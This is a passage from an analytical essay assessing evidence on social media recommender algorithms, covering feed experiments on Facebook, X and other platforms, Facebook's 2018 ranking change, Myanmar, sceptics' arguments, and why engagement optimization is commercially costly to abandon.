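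### The dispute over Meta's role

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's independent observer. He called the studies rigorous and carefully checked, but criticized who decided what to study and how. Iyer reports that Wagner concluded Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers".

The academics say they proposed and selected the questions and designs themselves. Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons, according to Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. Nyhan and colleagues add that Meta could not block publication and did not pay the academics, and that the team registered its analysis plan before the data were available. These rules make it unlikely that Meta suppressed or distorted a result. They answer Wagner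 less well, because an outsider can hardly dispute a company's judgment that its own system makes a design infeasible.

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) later criticized Guess and colleagues for not reporting that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, to limit claims of voter fraud and other untrustworthy news. These changes altered the ranked feed of the people who were compared with the chronological group. According to *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024), the criticism appeared as a letter in *Science*, which had published the original study.

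Bagchi and colleagues used a separate set of Meta's data to estimate the effect of the emergency changes. Untrustworthy news fell by about 24% as a share of all news views in a period that overlapped with the experiment. Guess and colleagues had reported 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. The emergency changes could account for much of that difference.

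If the emergency changes removed 24% of the untrustworthy posts the ranked feed would otherwise have shown, a rough calculation suggests that the ordinary ranked feed would still have had 22% fewer than the chronological feed, instead of 41% fewer. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, the ranked feed would have had about 78 instead of 59. The correction could be smaller, since the changes came only about halfway through the experiment, or larger, because a surge of election misinformation at the time may have hidden part of the drop. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently.

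Guess and colleagues had conceded in their paper that results might differ "if a different content ranking system were used" in place of the usual one. That caveat allows for other replacements for Facebook's ranking, but it only partly answers Bagchi and colleagues, who object that the ranking in the comparison group changed.

The emergency changes may also have affected the finding about attitudes, because the project measured them after election day, when Facebook was probably ranking the feed more cautiously than usual. A comparison with Facebook's ordinary feed might have shown an effect on polarization, though nobody has evidence that it would have. Bagchi and colleagues note that the public still does not know exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did, so outsiders cannot precisely correct the original results.

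### Switching X's algorithm on and off

All three Meta experiments took something away from people who already had ranked feeds. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested turning the algorithm both on and off, without the company's help. In 2023 X let users choose between an algorithmic feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". The researchers recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, asked which feed they normally used and paid them to stay on a randomly chosen one for about seven weeks between July and September that year. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey, and 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

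About three-quarters of the participants started on the algorithmic feed, which was X's default. The researchers compared people who switched feeds with people who started on the same feed and stayed there. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations. For political attitudes, positive numbers mean a move towards conservative or pro-Kremlin positions.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
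|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Every effect of switching the algorithm on was statistically significant except the one on partisanship and affective polarization, while no effect of switching it off was significant. Among people who started with the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched to the algorithm considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

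An effect of 0.12 standard deviations on the combined index would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so the real effect could be a third as large or nearly double. This estimate comes from the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed. The estimates for switching the algorithm off come from 3,759 people, so a small sample cannot explain why that change seemed to have no effect.

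Gauthier and colleagues gave some participants a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. The average post had 13,212 likes in the algorithmic feed and 2,781 in the chronological one. Posts from news organizations made up 27% of the chronological feed and 11% of the algorithmic one, while posts from political activists made up 22% and 27%. The political balance differed less, with conservative posts making up 31% of political posts in the chronological feed and 34% in the algorithmic one.

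The researchers attribute the asymmetry to people continuing to follow accounts they found through the algorithm. Once a user follows a recommended account, its posts also appear in the chronological feed, so the user still sees them after the algorithm is switched off. This would explain why people who had used the algorithm for a long time did not change when they gave it up.

Several findings fit this explanation. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The increase in followed activists came entirely from conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues also examined what people's chronological feeds showed, or would have shown, after the seven weeks. Posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common in the chronological feeds of people who had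 been given the algorithm. But only 599 participants ran the extension at the end, and most of them had started on the algorithmic feed, so this last comparison rests on a small group.

The experiment cannot show that the followed accounts caused the change in attitudes, because the researchers randomly assigned participants' feeds but not the accounts they followed. The asymmetry may also reflect differences between the people who had chosen each feed. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated, and used X more for news. Adjusting for these differences did not alter the results, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could have influenced both the choice of feed and the reaction to a new one. Many of the people who had chosen the chronological feed had probably seen the algorithmic one first, since it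 was the default. The results are therefore weaker evidence about people who have never used a ranked feed than the researchers' phrase "initial exposure" suggests.

The experiment also doesn't show why the algorithm favoured conservative posts. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argued in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the shift could have occurred because the algorithm ranked posts for engagement and the most engaging political posts at the time happened to be conservative. If he is right, the same algorithm could push users to the left in another country or another year. Gauthier and colleagues think the effects also depend on the preferences of a platform's owner, but they note that an earlier analysis had found Twitter's algorithm favouring right-wing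 content well before Elon Musk bought the company.

This is the closest that an experiment on a live platform has come to the loop in the simulations. A feed changed whom people followed, and their new choices changed what later feeds could show them. But the experiment gives limited support to Russell's claim that algorithms make people more extreme because extreme people are easier to predict. The participants' views on current issues moved towards what the feed contained, and the gap in warmth between the parties stayed the same. The results seem to have come mainly from Republicans and independents. Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to test the difference between the groups reliably.

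The asymmetry also matters for whether people could reverse what feeds do, since turning off the algorithm for seven weeks did not undo its apparent effects. This is far from proof that the effects are irreversible. Participants continued to follow the accounts they had already followed, and anyone can unfollow an account.

### Moving hostile posts down the feed

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once. It can remove outrage from strangers and bring in more unreliable news from acquaintances, and the effects may cancel out. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2024) changed the ranking of only one kind of content. A browser extension sent posts from X to a language model as the feed loaded. The model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes, and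 the extension moved them up or down.

Over the ten-day experiment, people who saw fewer of these posts grew warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more grew colder. The shift was 2.1 degrees on the feeling thermometer. Quattrociocchi told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that a change of about two degrees matches roughly three years of ordinary change in American attitudes. This comparison gives a sense of scale, but it can mislead because the change in survey answers may fade when the experiment ends, while a national trend lasts for decades.

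Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer test on more platforms. They held a competition for ranking algorithms that might improve relations between political groups, chose three entries and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, their browser extension applied these algorithms to the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of American desktop users. Of the 9,386 people in the sample, 2,729 kept their ordinary feeds.

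One algorithm ranked posts higher if they showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning, and another did the same but also ranked insults and moral outrage lower. A third replaced some political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes of the two parties, such as a liberal taking a typically conservative position. A fourth replaced them with posts that average Democrats and average Republicans would both value, according to a language model's predictions. The last added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum, which made up at most 15% of the feed.

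Taken together, the five algorithms reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 s.d. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because they grew cooler towards their own. Only two algorithms had significant effects individually. The one that pushed down outrage reduced the index by 0.042 s.d., and the one that added news reduced it by 0.044. The estimates for the other three were also reductions. Trust in people in general rose slightly, but Stray and colleagues found no effect on empathy between the groups, support for political violence, well-being or knowledge of the news.

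The polarization result is small enough to call for some caution. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, so one false positive at the usual threshold would not be surprising. More than 17,000 people installed the extension, but only 3,739 answered the final survey, although the researchers found no sign that people dropped out of some groups more than others. Chance is a less likely explanation because the five algorithms agreed and Piccardi and colleagues found a similar result. The study may also underestimate what the algorithms could do, because the extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

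Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Outsiders may have been able to beat X's engineers at keeping people on the site because the formula that Twitter published in 2023 mainly rewarded actions such as likes and replies, which don't necessarily increase with time spent.

However, participants with the new algorithms reported slightly worse experiences on social media than the comparison group, by 0.038 standard deviations. The decline was largest for the feeds that added news or challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that news and posts that contradict people's beliefs are often unpleasant, and that people may have valued some of the posts that were replaced.

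Engagement can also diverge from what people want under a platform's ordinary ranking. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied how Twitter users felt about the posts the algorithm chose for them. According to Stray and colleagues, the study found that users felt angry or sad when they saw the political tweets the algorithm recommended. The formula gives a reply the same weight whether the person enjoyed the exchange or wished they had never seen the post. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge shows that fixing this is harder than removing whatever makes people angry, because making a feed less divisive can also make people like it less.

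### Why the results differ

The share of posts that are political varies widely between platforms. Nyhan and colleagues estimated that political posts made up about 7% of the median user's Facebook feed in 2020. In the X experiment, Gauthier and colleagues classified about half of the posts in both feeds as political. The two teams used different methods to classify posts, but the gap is too large to be due to that alone. A change in ranking on X therefore alters much more of a person's political reading than the same change on Facebook.

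If Gauthier and colleagues are right about followed accounts, switching the algorithmic feed on probably also has a different effect from switching it off. Their null result for switching it off agrees with the Meta experiments, which all removed or reduced something. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content because increasing it would have been ethically doubtful, but they warned that an increase might raise polarization more than a reduction lowers it.

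Yet the extensions tested by Piccardi and colleagues and in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge changed attitudes among people who were already using ranked feeds. This is probably because the extensions could push down or replace a hostile post even if it came from an account the user followed. A chronological feed can't do this, because it shows whatever those accounts post. People who want less hostility in their feeds may therefore gain little by turning the algorithm off and more by using a different one.

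The effect of a ranking change also depends on which posts it targets. Nyhan and colleagues reduced posts from like-minded sources, but most of those posts were neither political nor rude. Piccardi and colleagues selected posts for their hostility. They noted that earlier attempts to show people more content from the other party had sometimes lowered polarization and sometimes raised it, which makes sense if a post's tone matters as much as its political side. However, chronological feeds on Facebook cut uncivil content by almost half without measurably changing polarization, though uncivil posts were already rare there and the feeds also contained more political and untrustworthy content.

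Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of outcome. Views on a current investigation or war can change within weeks, but long-time partisans seldom switch parties within a few months. University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) gives this as a possible reason why the X experiment changed opinions on issues but not partisanship. This cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Nyhan and colleagues also measured positions on issues and found no effect. However, the two experiments contradict each other less than their headlines do, because the effect that Gauthier and colleagues found on their combined index, 0.12 standard deviations, is about the smallest that Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out.

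The timing of the experiments does not fully explain why their results differ. Nyhan and colleagues suggest that attitudes are especially hard to change during a bitter presidential election, and the X experiment took place more than a year before one. But the Prosocial Ranking Challenge ran through the 2024 election and still found a reduction in polarization. Longer experiments have not produced larger effects. The ten-day test on X found a shift of 2.1 degrees and the six-month test on three platforms found 1.5, while three months of changes on Facebook had no measurable effect. The experiments changed different things, so comparing them can't show how the effect of any one feed builds up over time.

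Study length is a particular problem for research on YouTube, where critics have worried about filter bubbles, meaning feeds that rarely show people views they don't already hold. Gauthier and colleagues cite studies of Google's search engine and of YouTube that found little evidence of them. One of these, by Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024), used automated accounts to estimate the effect of YouTube's recommender. This method can show what the recommender offers, but not whether it changes people's opinions. Liu and colleagues (2025) tested people, and their paper's title reports "limited polarization effects" from "short-term exposure" to filter-bubble recommendations. Stray and colleagues group that work with laboratory studies on simulated platforms, whose results may not hold in ordinary use. The YouTube evidence makes a rapid slide into extremism look unlikely for most viewers, but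 it doesn't rule out a slow one.

How researchers gain access to a platform also limits what they can learn. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) compares the available methods. A partnership with a company lets researchers change the real ranking system, but few academics get one, and the company chooses who does. A browser extension needs no permission, but it alters only what reaches one person's screen. Condom-Tibau and colleagues favour open platforms such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build their own recommender and test it with real users.

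All the feed experiments described here had American participants, most of whom were already regular users. Like A/B tests, these experiments also miss effects that appear only when everyone's feed changes. Stray and colleagues expect that changing the feed for all users would reduce polarization more than their experiment did, because creators would adapt to what the new ranking rewarded.

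## Are the effects on the world as large as the definition requires?

To be prepotent, recommenders would need an impact as large as everything humanity has done to the Earth. The feed experiments found average shifts in attitude of at most about 0.12 standard deviations. A small effect on each person could still have a large effect on the world if it reached billions of people, or if political parties, publishers and governments changed their behaviour because of the feeds.

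### How much attention the feeds take

Meta (2026) reported that an average of 3.64 billion people a day used its apps in September 2026, 3% more than a year earlier. The figure overstates the audience for feeds because it includes people who only sent a message. It covers Messenger and WhatsApp as well as Facebook and Instagram, according to KSAT's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026). *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of users across all social media at nearly 5 billion.

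Neither figure includes time spent, so estimating total attention requires assumptions. The estimate below assumes that users average one to two hours a day and spend 50–80% of that time on ranked feeds and the rest on messages, searches and visits to particular accounts. The lower share is consistent with a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), which reported that people spent most of their time on Facebook in its main feed.

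| Step | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Users of social media (published estimate) | 5 billion | 5 billion |
| Hours per user per day (assumed) | 1 | 2 |
| Total hours per day | 5 billion | 10 billion |
| Share of time in ranked feeds (assumed) | 50% | 80% |
| Hours per day in ranked feeds | 2.5 billion | 8 billion |
| Share of humanity's waking hours (8 billion people × 16 hours) | 2% | 6% |

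People would spend many of these hours on social media even without ranking. In the 2020 experiment, participants with chronological feeds spent 21% less time on Facebook. If the same held everywhere, ranking would account for 0.5 to 1.7 billion hours a day, or about 0.4–1.3% of humanity's waking time. This estimate is probably too high, because participants moved some of their Facebook time to TikTok and YouTube, which still had recommenders.

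The recommender's influence also varies within those hours. In 2021 and 2022, posts from sources that users had chosen to follow made up 30–40% of views in Facebook feeds, according to Meta's own reports, cited in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026). The software ranked these posts, but users had chosen the sources.

BestMediaInfo's *Meta Q3 ad revenue jumps 26 per cent as AI lifts engagement* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in October 2025 that AI recommendations were lifting engagement, with time spent up 5% on Facebook and 10% on Threads. He also described a plan to combine the recommenders of Facebook, Instagram and Meta's advertising into one system. These are a company's claims to its investors, and other changes to the apps could explain part of the growth.

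How much the feeds change the world depends on what people do differently because of them, not just on how long people use them. The feeds influence several percent of humanity's waking hours, which is an extraordinary amount for one kind of software. But television has also filled hours of people's days for decades, and few would say that it changed the Earth as much as farming did.

### What trials on individuals miss

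Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that feed experiments probably underestimate effects on society, because everyone outside the experiment keeps the old feed. They cite an experiment in which Facebook let American users announce that they had voted and see how many others had done so. It produced about 60,000 extra votes among these users and another 280,000 through their friends, so counting only the direct effects would have missed more than four-fifths of the total.

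Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) point out in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, a review of 144 studies, that influence between friends also reaches the control group. If a treated user persuades a friend in the control group to vote, the total effect grows but the measured difference between the groups shrinks.

But we can't multiply every trial result by five. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that interactions between people can also weaken or even reverse an effect. For example, a feed that helps one party might provoke its opponents into organizing.

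Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that short experiments on social media may reveal little about the effects of years of use. They give the example of smokers who quit for two weeks. These smokers tend to become irritable and gain weight, so a trial that ended then would suggest that smoking was good for them.

Even a tiny effect can matter if enough people experience it, as Walsh (2019) warned in *Experiments in Social Media* when discussing research on platforms. Elections are the clearest case, because a small change in the vote can reverse the result.

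Suppose that 10 million people vote and candidate A is about to lose to candidate B by 49.5% to 50.5%, a margin of 100,000 votes. Suppose also that voters' preferences between the two follow a bell curve, that everyone votes for the candidate they prefer, and that a feed moves every voter towards A by 0.03 standard deviations. Because the dividing line between A's and B's voters is near the middle of the curve, the shift moves about 1.2% of voters (0.03 × 0.4) from B to A. A takes about 120,000 votes from B and wins by about 140,000.

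A shift of 0.03 is a quarter of the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out in their Facebook experiment. So a trial can find no significant effect even if the true effect is large enough to decide this election.

The assumptions are generous, however. If only half the voters use the feed, and only a quarter of the shift in attitude carries over into votes, A takes 15,000 votes from B. That would overturn a lead of just under 30,000, or 0.3 percentage points. Few national elections are that close, and the effects partly cancel out when feeds push voters in different directions. A recommender could therefore decide an election, but we cannot tell from the feed experiments whether one ever has.

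### Facebook's change of 2018

Trials on individuals also don't measure the effects of people adapting what they post to the ranking. If a political party becomes more aggressive because aggressive posts reach more people, users with chronological feeds read the harsher posts too, and so do journalists who report on them. The best-documented example followed Facebook's decision in January 2018 to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions".

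Hagey and Horwitz based their account on internal company documents. Reshares and substantial comments each counted 30 times as much as a like, and an emotional reaction counted five times as much. Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice, predicting that people would spend less time on Facebook but that the time would be better for them. According to the documents, the company also had a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and employees feared that people might eventually stop using the platform.

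Publishers soon noticed the effects of the new formula. That autumn, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of one of his company's posts, a list of things that almost all white people were supposedly guilty of saying. It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, and many of the comments were from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. News videos and articles about animals did poorly. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". Peretti had his own reasons to object, because BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of the year. But Facebook's data scientists took up his complaint and concluded that Facebook's approach had harmed political and news content.

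Political parties described the same pressure. In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social-media team had gone from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India. Some European parties told Facebook that they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform. If they were right, a ranking formula affected the choices open to every voter, including those who had never used Facebook.

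These are the parties' own accounts, and politicians have an obvious reason to blame an algorithm for their tone. A *Washington Post* report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021) compared the Polish complaints with an outside analysis by Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender. He found that negative posts were more likely to be widely shared after 2018, as the parties had said. But Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had already turned more negative when it lost power in 2015, and the governing party, Law and Justice, became more positive on its main page after 2018. Batorski's data covered only official pages, and much of the parties' fighting took place elsewhere. His findings are stronger evidence that Facebook rewarded negative posts than that this changed how the largest parties behaved.

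Some evidence also suggests that Facebook's users don't reward negativity everywhere. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) examined Facebook posts by news outlets in six countries, including Poland. Negative posts generally drew less engagement than others, especially if they were about politics, though the effect varied widely between outlets. The finding may not apply to parties, which have narrower audiences than news outlets and whose followers may enjoy an attack on the other side.

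In the United States, Zaman and colleagues studied posts from a sample of the pages and groups that 1,115 Facebook users followed. They used data from the years before the 2018 change to forecast what would have happened without it. The political share of posts was 15.5% higher than forecast in the first year and 22.1% higher after four years. These increases are relative, so a share of 16% would rise to about 18.5% in the first year. The number of political posts hardly changed, so the number of non-political posts must have fallen.

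Zaman and colleagues conclude that the new ranking filtered non-political posts out of people's feeds. But they counted the posts that pages published, and a low-ranked post still counts as published. Their data fit better with non-political pages publishing less once their posts reached fewer people, which would be another case of producers adapting. Their method also treats any other departure from earlier trends as Facebook's effect, including changes caused by the 2018 congressional elections or the pandemic.

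The change may have helped local Republican parties more than local Democratic ones. In *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022) found that shares of local Republican parties' posts doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties in the first half of 2019, although the Democrats posted more often. Reuning and colleagues say only that it "seems possible" that the algorithm was responsible.

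Facebook later used the same power to reduce the reach of news. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) analysed 7.9 billion reactions to posts from 40 American news organizations and concluded that ranking changes had substantially reduced the visibility of news until Meta ended the policy in January 2025. Reactions measure views imperfectly, but the conclusion matches Meta's announced plans.

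With one revision of its ranking formula, Facebook altered the incentives of publishers and politicians in Europe, Asia and North America, and its own staff thought the result was bad for politics. Its spokesman told the *Wall Street Journal* that the change was not "the source of the world's divisions", and he was right that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it.

### Myanmar

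The gravest harm investigators have linked to Facebook occurred in Myanmar. From August 2017 the country's army killed thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. In 2018 the United Nations fact-finding mission on Myanmar called for senior generals to be investigated for genocide. It described Facebook as a useful instrument for people spreading hatred in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. It also called the company's response slow and ineffective.

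In *The Social Atrocity* (2022), Amnesty International concluded that Facebook's algorithms had actively amplified hatred of the Rohingya and that Meta had substantially contributed to the abuses they suffered.

The army planned the attacks, carried them out and spread propaganda on Facebook. It had persecuted the Rohingya before without the help of a recommender. Its operations drove more than 200,000 of them into Bangladesh in 1978, and a similar number fled in 1991 and 1992. Nationalist monks, politicians and ordinary users also wrote and shared hateful posts.

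Weak moderation also played a part. Facebook had very few moderators who could read Burmese in the years before the attacks, and it continued to neglect countries outside the United States afterwards. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2020, only 13% of the hours Facebook spent finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content went to the rest of the world. A call to violence that stays up because no moderator can read it would also appear in a chronological feed.

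The recommender's own contribution was therefore the extra audience it gave such posts, and whatever that audience did as a result. Neither the UN mission nor Amnesty could measure how much less violence there would have been without it. The 2018 formula can't have contributed to the attacks of 2017, though Facebook already ranked posts by engagement before then. Hagey and Horwitz report that by April 2020 the company was limiting the boost in Myanmar and Ethiopia for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. It evidently saw a risk in how its ranking worked there.

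On this evidence, Facebook's recommender probably helped people who were inciting an atrocity reach a larger audience. That is a very serious finding, but it is far from evidence of an impact on the world as large as humanity's.

### The sceptics' case

Budak and colleagues argue that public debate exaggerates how much false and extremist content people see, how far algorithms are responsible for that exposure, and how much harm the content does. Large counts of such posts often mislead because the platforms carry so many more posts in total. The press widely repeated that posts by Russian trolls had reached up to 126 million people on Facebook before the 2016 American election. But those posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their feeds, or one post in 25,000. A user who saw 267 posts a day, the average in Nyhan and colleagues' later experiment, would see one troll post about every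 three months.

Exposure is also very uneven. In the second half of 2020, 6.3% of YouTube users accounted for 79.8% of exposure to extremist channels. Many of them already held hostile views and sought out the videos by subscribing to the channels or following links from other sites. Only 0.4% of YouTube's recommendations led to videos from extremist channels. In an experiment, automated accounts trained on real people's viewing histories followed the recommendations and watched less partisan content than those people had. Viewers' preferences seem to matter more than the recommender in these cases.

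As for harm, political polarization and social-media use have grown together, but that does not show that one caused the other. When researchers had Americans stop using Facebook, their affective polarization did not measurably change, although their positions on issues became less polarized. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who stopped using Facebook became less positive about other groups. Budak and colleagues discuss France's yellow-vest protesters, who organized on Facebook in a country that has had street protests since the Revolution. Facebook shaped how they protested, but it is unclear whether the protests would have been smaller without it.

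This is a strong argument against the belief that algorithms feed lies to most of the public. But it is narrower than the impact condition, because Budak and colleagues set aside other content, including material that is divisive but neither false nor extremist. Their statistics would not include an accurate but spiteful attack on a political opponent, like those that Facebook rewarded in Poland. They acknowledge that social media could make news producers more sensational, which would affect people who never see an extremist video.

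Serious harm is also possible when average exposure is low, because a small number of people can commit a great deal of violence. Budak and colleagues accept this, and want platforms to focus on the heaviest consumers of extreme content. They also expect people outside the United States and Western Europe to see more false and extremist material, because moderation there is weaker and news media are less reliable. Evidence from these regions is especially scarce, and *Misinformed about misinformation* reports that platforms are closing off access to data, particularly in poorer countries.

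The sceptics' argument about the algorithm relies partly on the 2020 experiment with chronological feeds. Facebook's emergency measures may largely explain that experiment's finding on untrustworthy content. The absence of an effect on attitudes is also weak evidence about society as a whole, for the reasons Bak-Coleman and colleagues give. Other researchers reject the sceptics' conclusion entirely. According to Scientific American, another commentary in *Nature*, which also published Budak and colleagues, called misinformation a "bigger threat to democracy" than people think.

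Another sceptical argument is that social media has serious problems, but recommenders are not their main cause. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated a platform with 500 users, each played by a language model with a profile based on an American survey respondent. The users could post, repost and follow one another.

The simulated users soon divided by party. About 92% of follows were within a party (a score of −0.84, calculated as cross-party follows minus same-party follows, divided by all follows). The top 10% of users collected 75–80% of all followers. More partisan users had slightly more followers, with a correlation of 0.11. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without a recommendation algorithm, because people repost what provokes them and then follow the accounts they find that way.

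But their basic platform included a recommender. Half of each user's timeline consisted of popular posts by people the user did not follow, which is a simple form of engagement ranking. The version that showed those posts in chronological order is a better test of the sceptical argument. In that version, segregation by party did not fall, and the link between partisanship and influence grew stronger, as the sceptics would expect. However, follower counts became much less unequal. The most-followed user had 56 followers instead of 203, and the Gini coefficient (0 is perfect equality, 1 is complete inequality) dropped from 0.83 to 0.51.

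The simulation therefore suggests that engagement ranking concentrates attention but isn't needed to divide people by party. It can't show whether ranking makes people more hostile or extreme, because Larooij and Törnberg measured who followed and reposted whom, not whether anyone's opinions changed. Language models given profiles that list a person's party may also behave more predictably than real people do. Larooij and Törnberg warn of built-in bias and call their findings a starting point.

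### Beside farming and industry

Surveys of attitudes might miss a historic transformation. Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that algorithms are displacing the processes by which societies decide which information to trust. Its example is a voter who believes Donald Trump won the 2020 election because he said so on Twitter and others in her feed agreed, even though election officials had followed long-established rules for counting votes and announcing the result. The essay calls the threat to such processes "existential". If it is right, recommenders could weaken an institution while hardly changing the average answer in a survey. But the essay does not measure how far the displacement has gone.

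Farming allowed the human population to grow from millions to billions, and it now takes up nearly half the world's habitable land. Industry multiplied what people produce many times over. It has also helped raise the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air by about half, mainly by burning fossil fuels.

Recommendation algorithms have had no comparable effect on the world. Even the physical infrastructure behind them is small relative to the world economy. Meta expects to make capital investments of $135–145 billion in 2026, much of it for other kinds of AI. Even if all of it were spent on feeds, it would equal only about a thousandth of the world's annual output.

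Even if the largest effects of recommenders are indirect, the transformation has to follow fairly reliably from their deployment for the condition to have any force. If a feed tipped a close election and the winner started a nuclear war, the feed would be one cause of a transformation of the Earth. But so would rain that kept some voters at home, and nobody would call the rain a technology with an impact as large as humanity's. Nobody has shown that feeds reliably produce wars, dictatorships or a failure to deal with climate change.

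A fairer objection is that recommenders are young. Farming spread over thousands of years, and someone who saw only its first two decades could have predicted little of its eventual effect. Ranked feeds might also have effects that take generations to appear. That possibility is a reason to keep measuring, but it isn't evidence that the effects will be as large as the definition requires.

On present evidence, recommenders do not meet the impact condition, and they fall so far short that better polling or longer trials are unlikely to change the answer. Their effects are smaller than those of even one of the two revolutions, so they don't qualify as transformative AI either. They do meet a weaker standard that we might call "globally significant", because they influence several percent of humanity's waking hours and a change to one company's formula altered political incentives on several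 continents.

No one yet knows how much recommenders have changed politics overall. Budak and colleagues suspect that researchers will never be able to determine the total effect of social media on society, like that of television. Isolating the recommender's share would be even harder.

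## Why is it costly for companies and users to give up engagement optimization?

A technology can be very hard to get rid of even if it falls far short of transforming the Earth, so the claim that entrenchment keeps recommenders running needs to be tested separately. How much companies and users lose by giving up engagement optimization depends on what replaces it. They lose a lot if a chronological feed replaces it, but can lose much less if companies keep it and change which kinds of engagement count.

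### How engagement becomes revenue

Meta earns nearly all its money from the advertisements it places among posts. In the last three months of 2025, advertising brought in $58.1 billion of its $59.9 billion revenue, according to Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026). Susan Li, the chief financial officer, told investors that revenue depends on how engaging the apps are and how well the company earns money from that engagement. In simplified form,

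advertising revenue = number of ads shown × average price per ad

People who scroll for longer see more ads. In that quarter, Meta showed 18% more ads than a year earlier, and the average price per ad rose 6%. Together, these increases imply revenue growth of about 25% (1.18 × 1.06 = 1.25), close to the 24% Meta reported. Li attributed the extra ads mainly to more engagement and more users, and less to packing more ads into the feed.

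In 2025, Meta reported revenue of $201 billion and net income of $60 billion. About 3.5 billion people use its apps each day, so its revenue was about $57 per person for the year, or 16 cents a day. Alphabet, which owns YouTube, depends less on feeds. YouTube's advertising brought in about $36 billion in 2024, roughly a tenth of Alphabet's revenue, while search advertising brought in more than half.

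Small improvements in ranking are worth a lot of money at this scale. Li said that changes in late 2025 raised views of ordinary Facebook posts and videos by 7%, and that this produced the largest quarterly revenue gain from Facebook product launches in two years, but she gave no dollar figure.

The 2020 election experiments allow a rough estimate of how much revenue Meta would lose by optimizing less for engagement. If all of Meta's apps lost 21% of their use, as Facebook did among participants with chronological feeds, and revenue fell in proportion, the company would have lost about $42 billion in revenue in 2025. With costs unchanged, that would have cut its pre-tax profit by about half. The true figure could well be lower, because WhatsApp has no comparable feed and advertisers might pay more for scarcer space. On the same assumptions, the 5% drop in use from removing reshared posts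 would have reduced revenue by $10 billion.

Meta has also become better at earning money from a given amount of scrolling. In the third quarter of 2026, it reported 10% more ads and a 14% higher average price per ad. Higher prices could help offset the revenue lost by making the feed less engaging, but they also make each extra minute of attention more valuable, which gives Meta more reason to keep optimizing for engagement.

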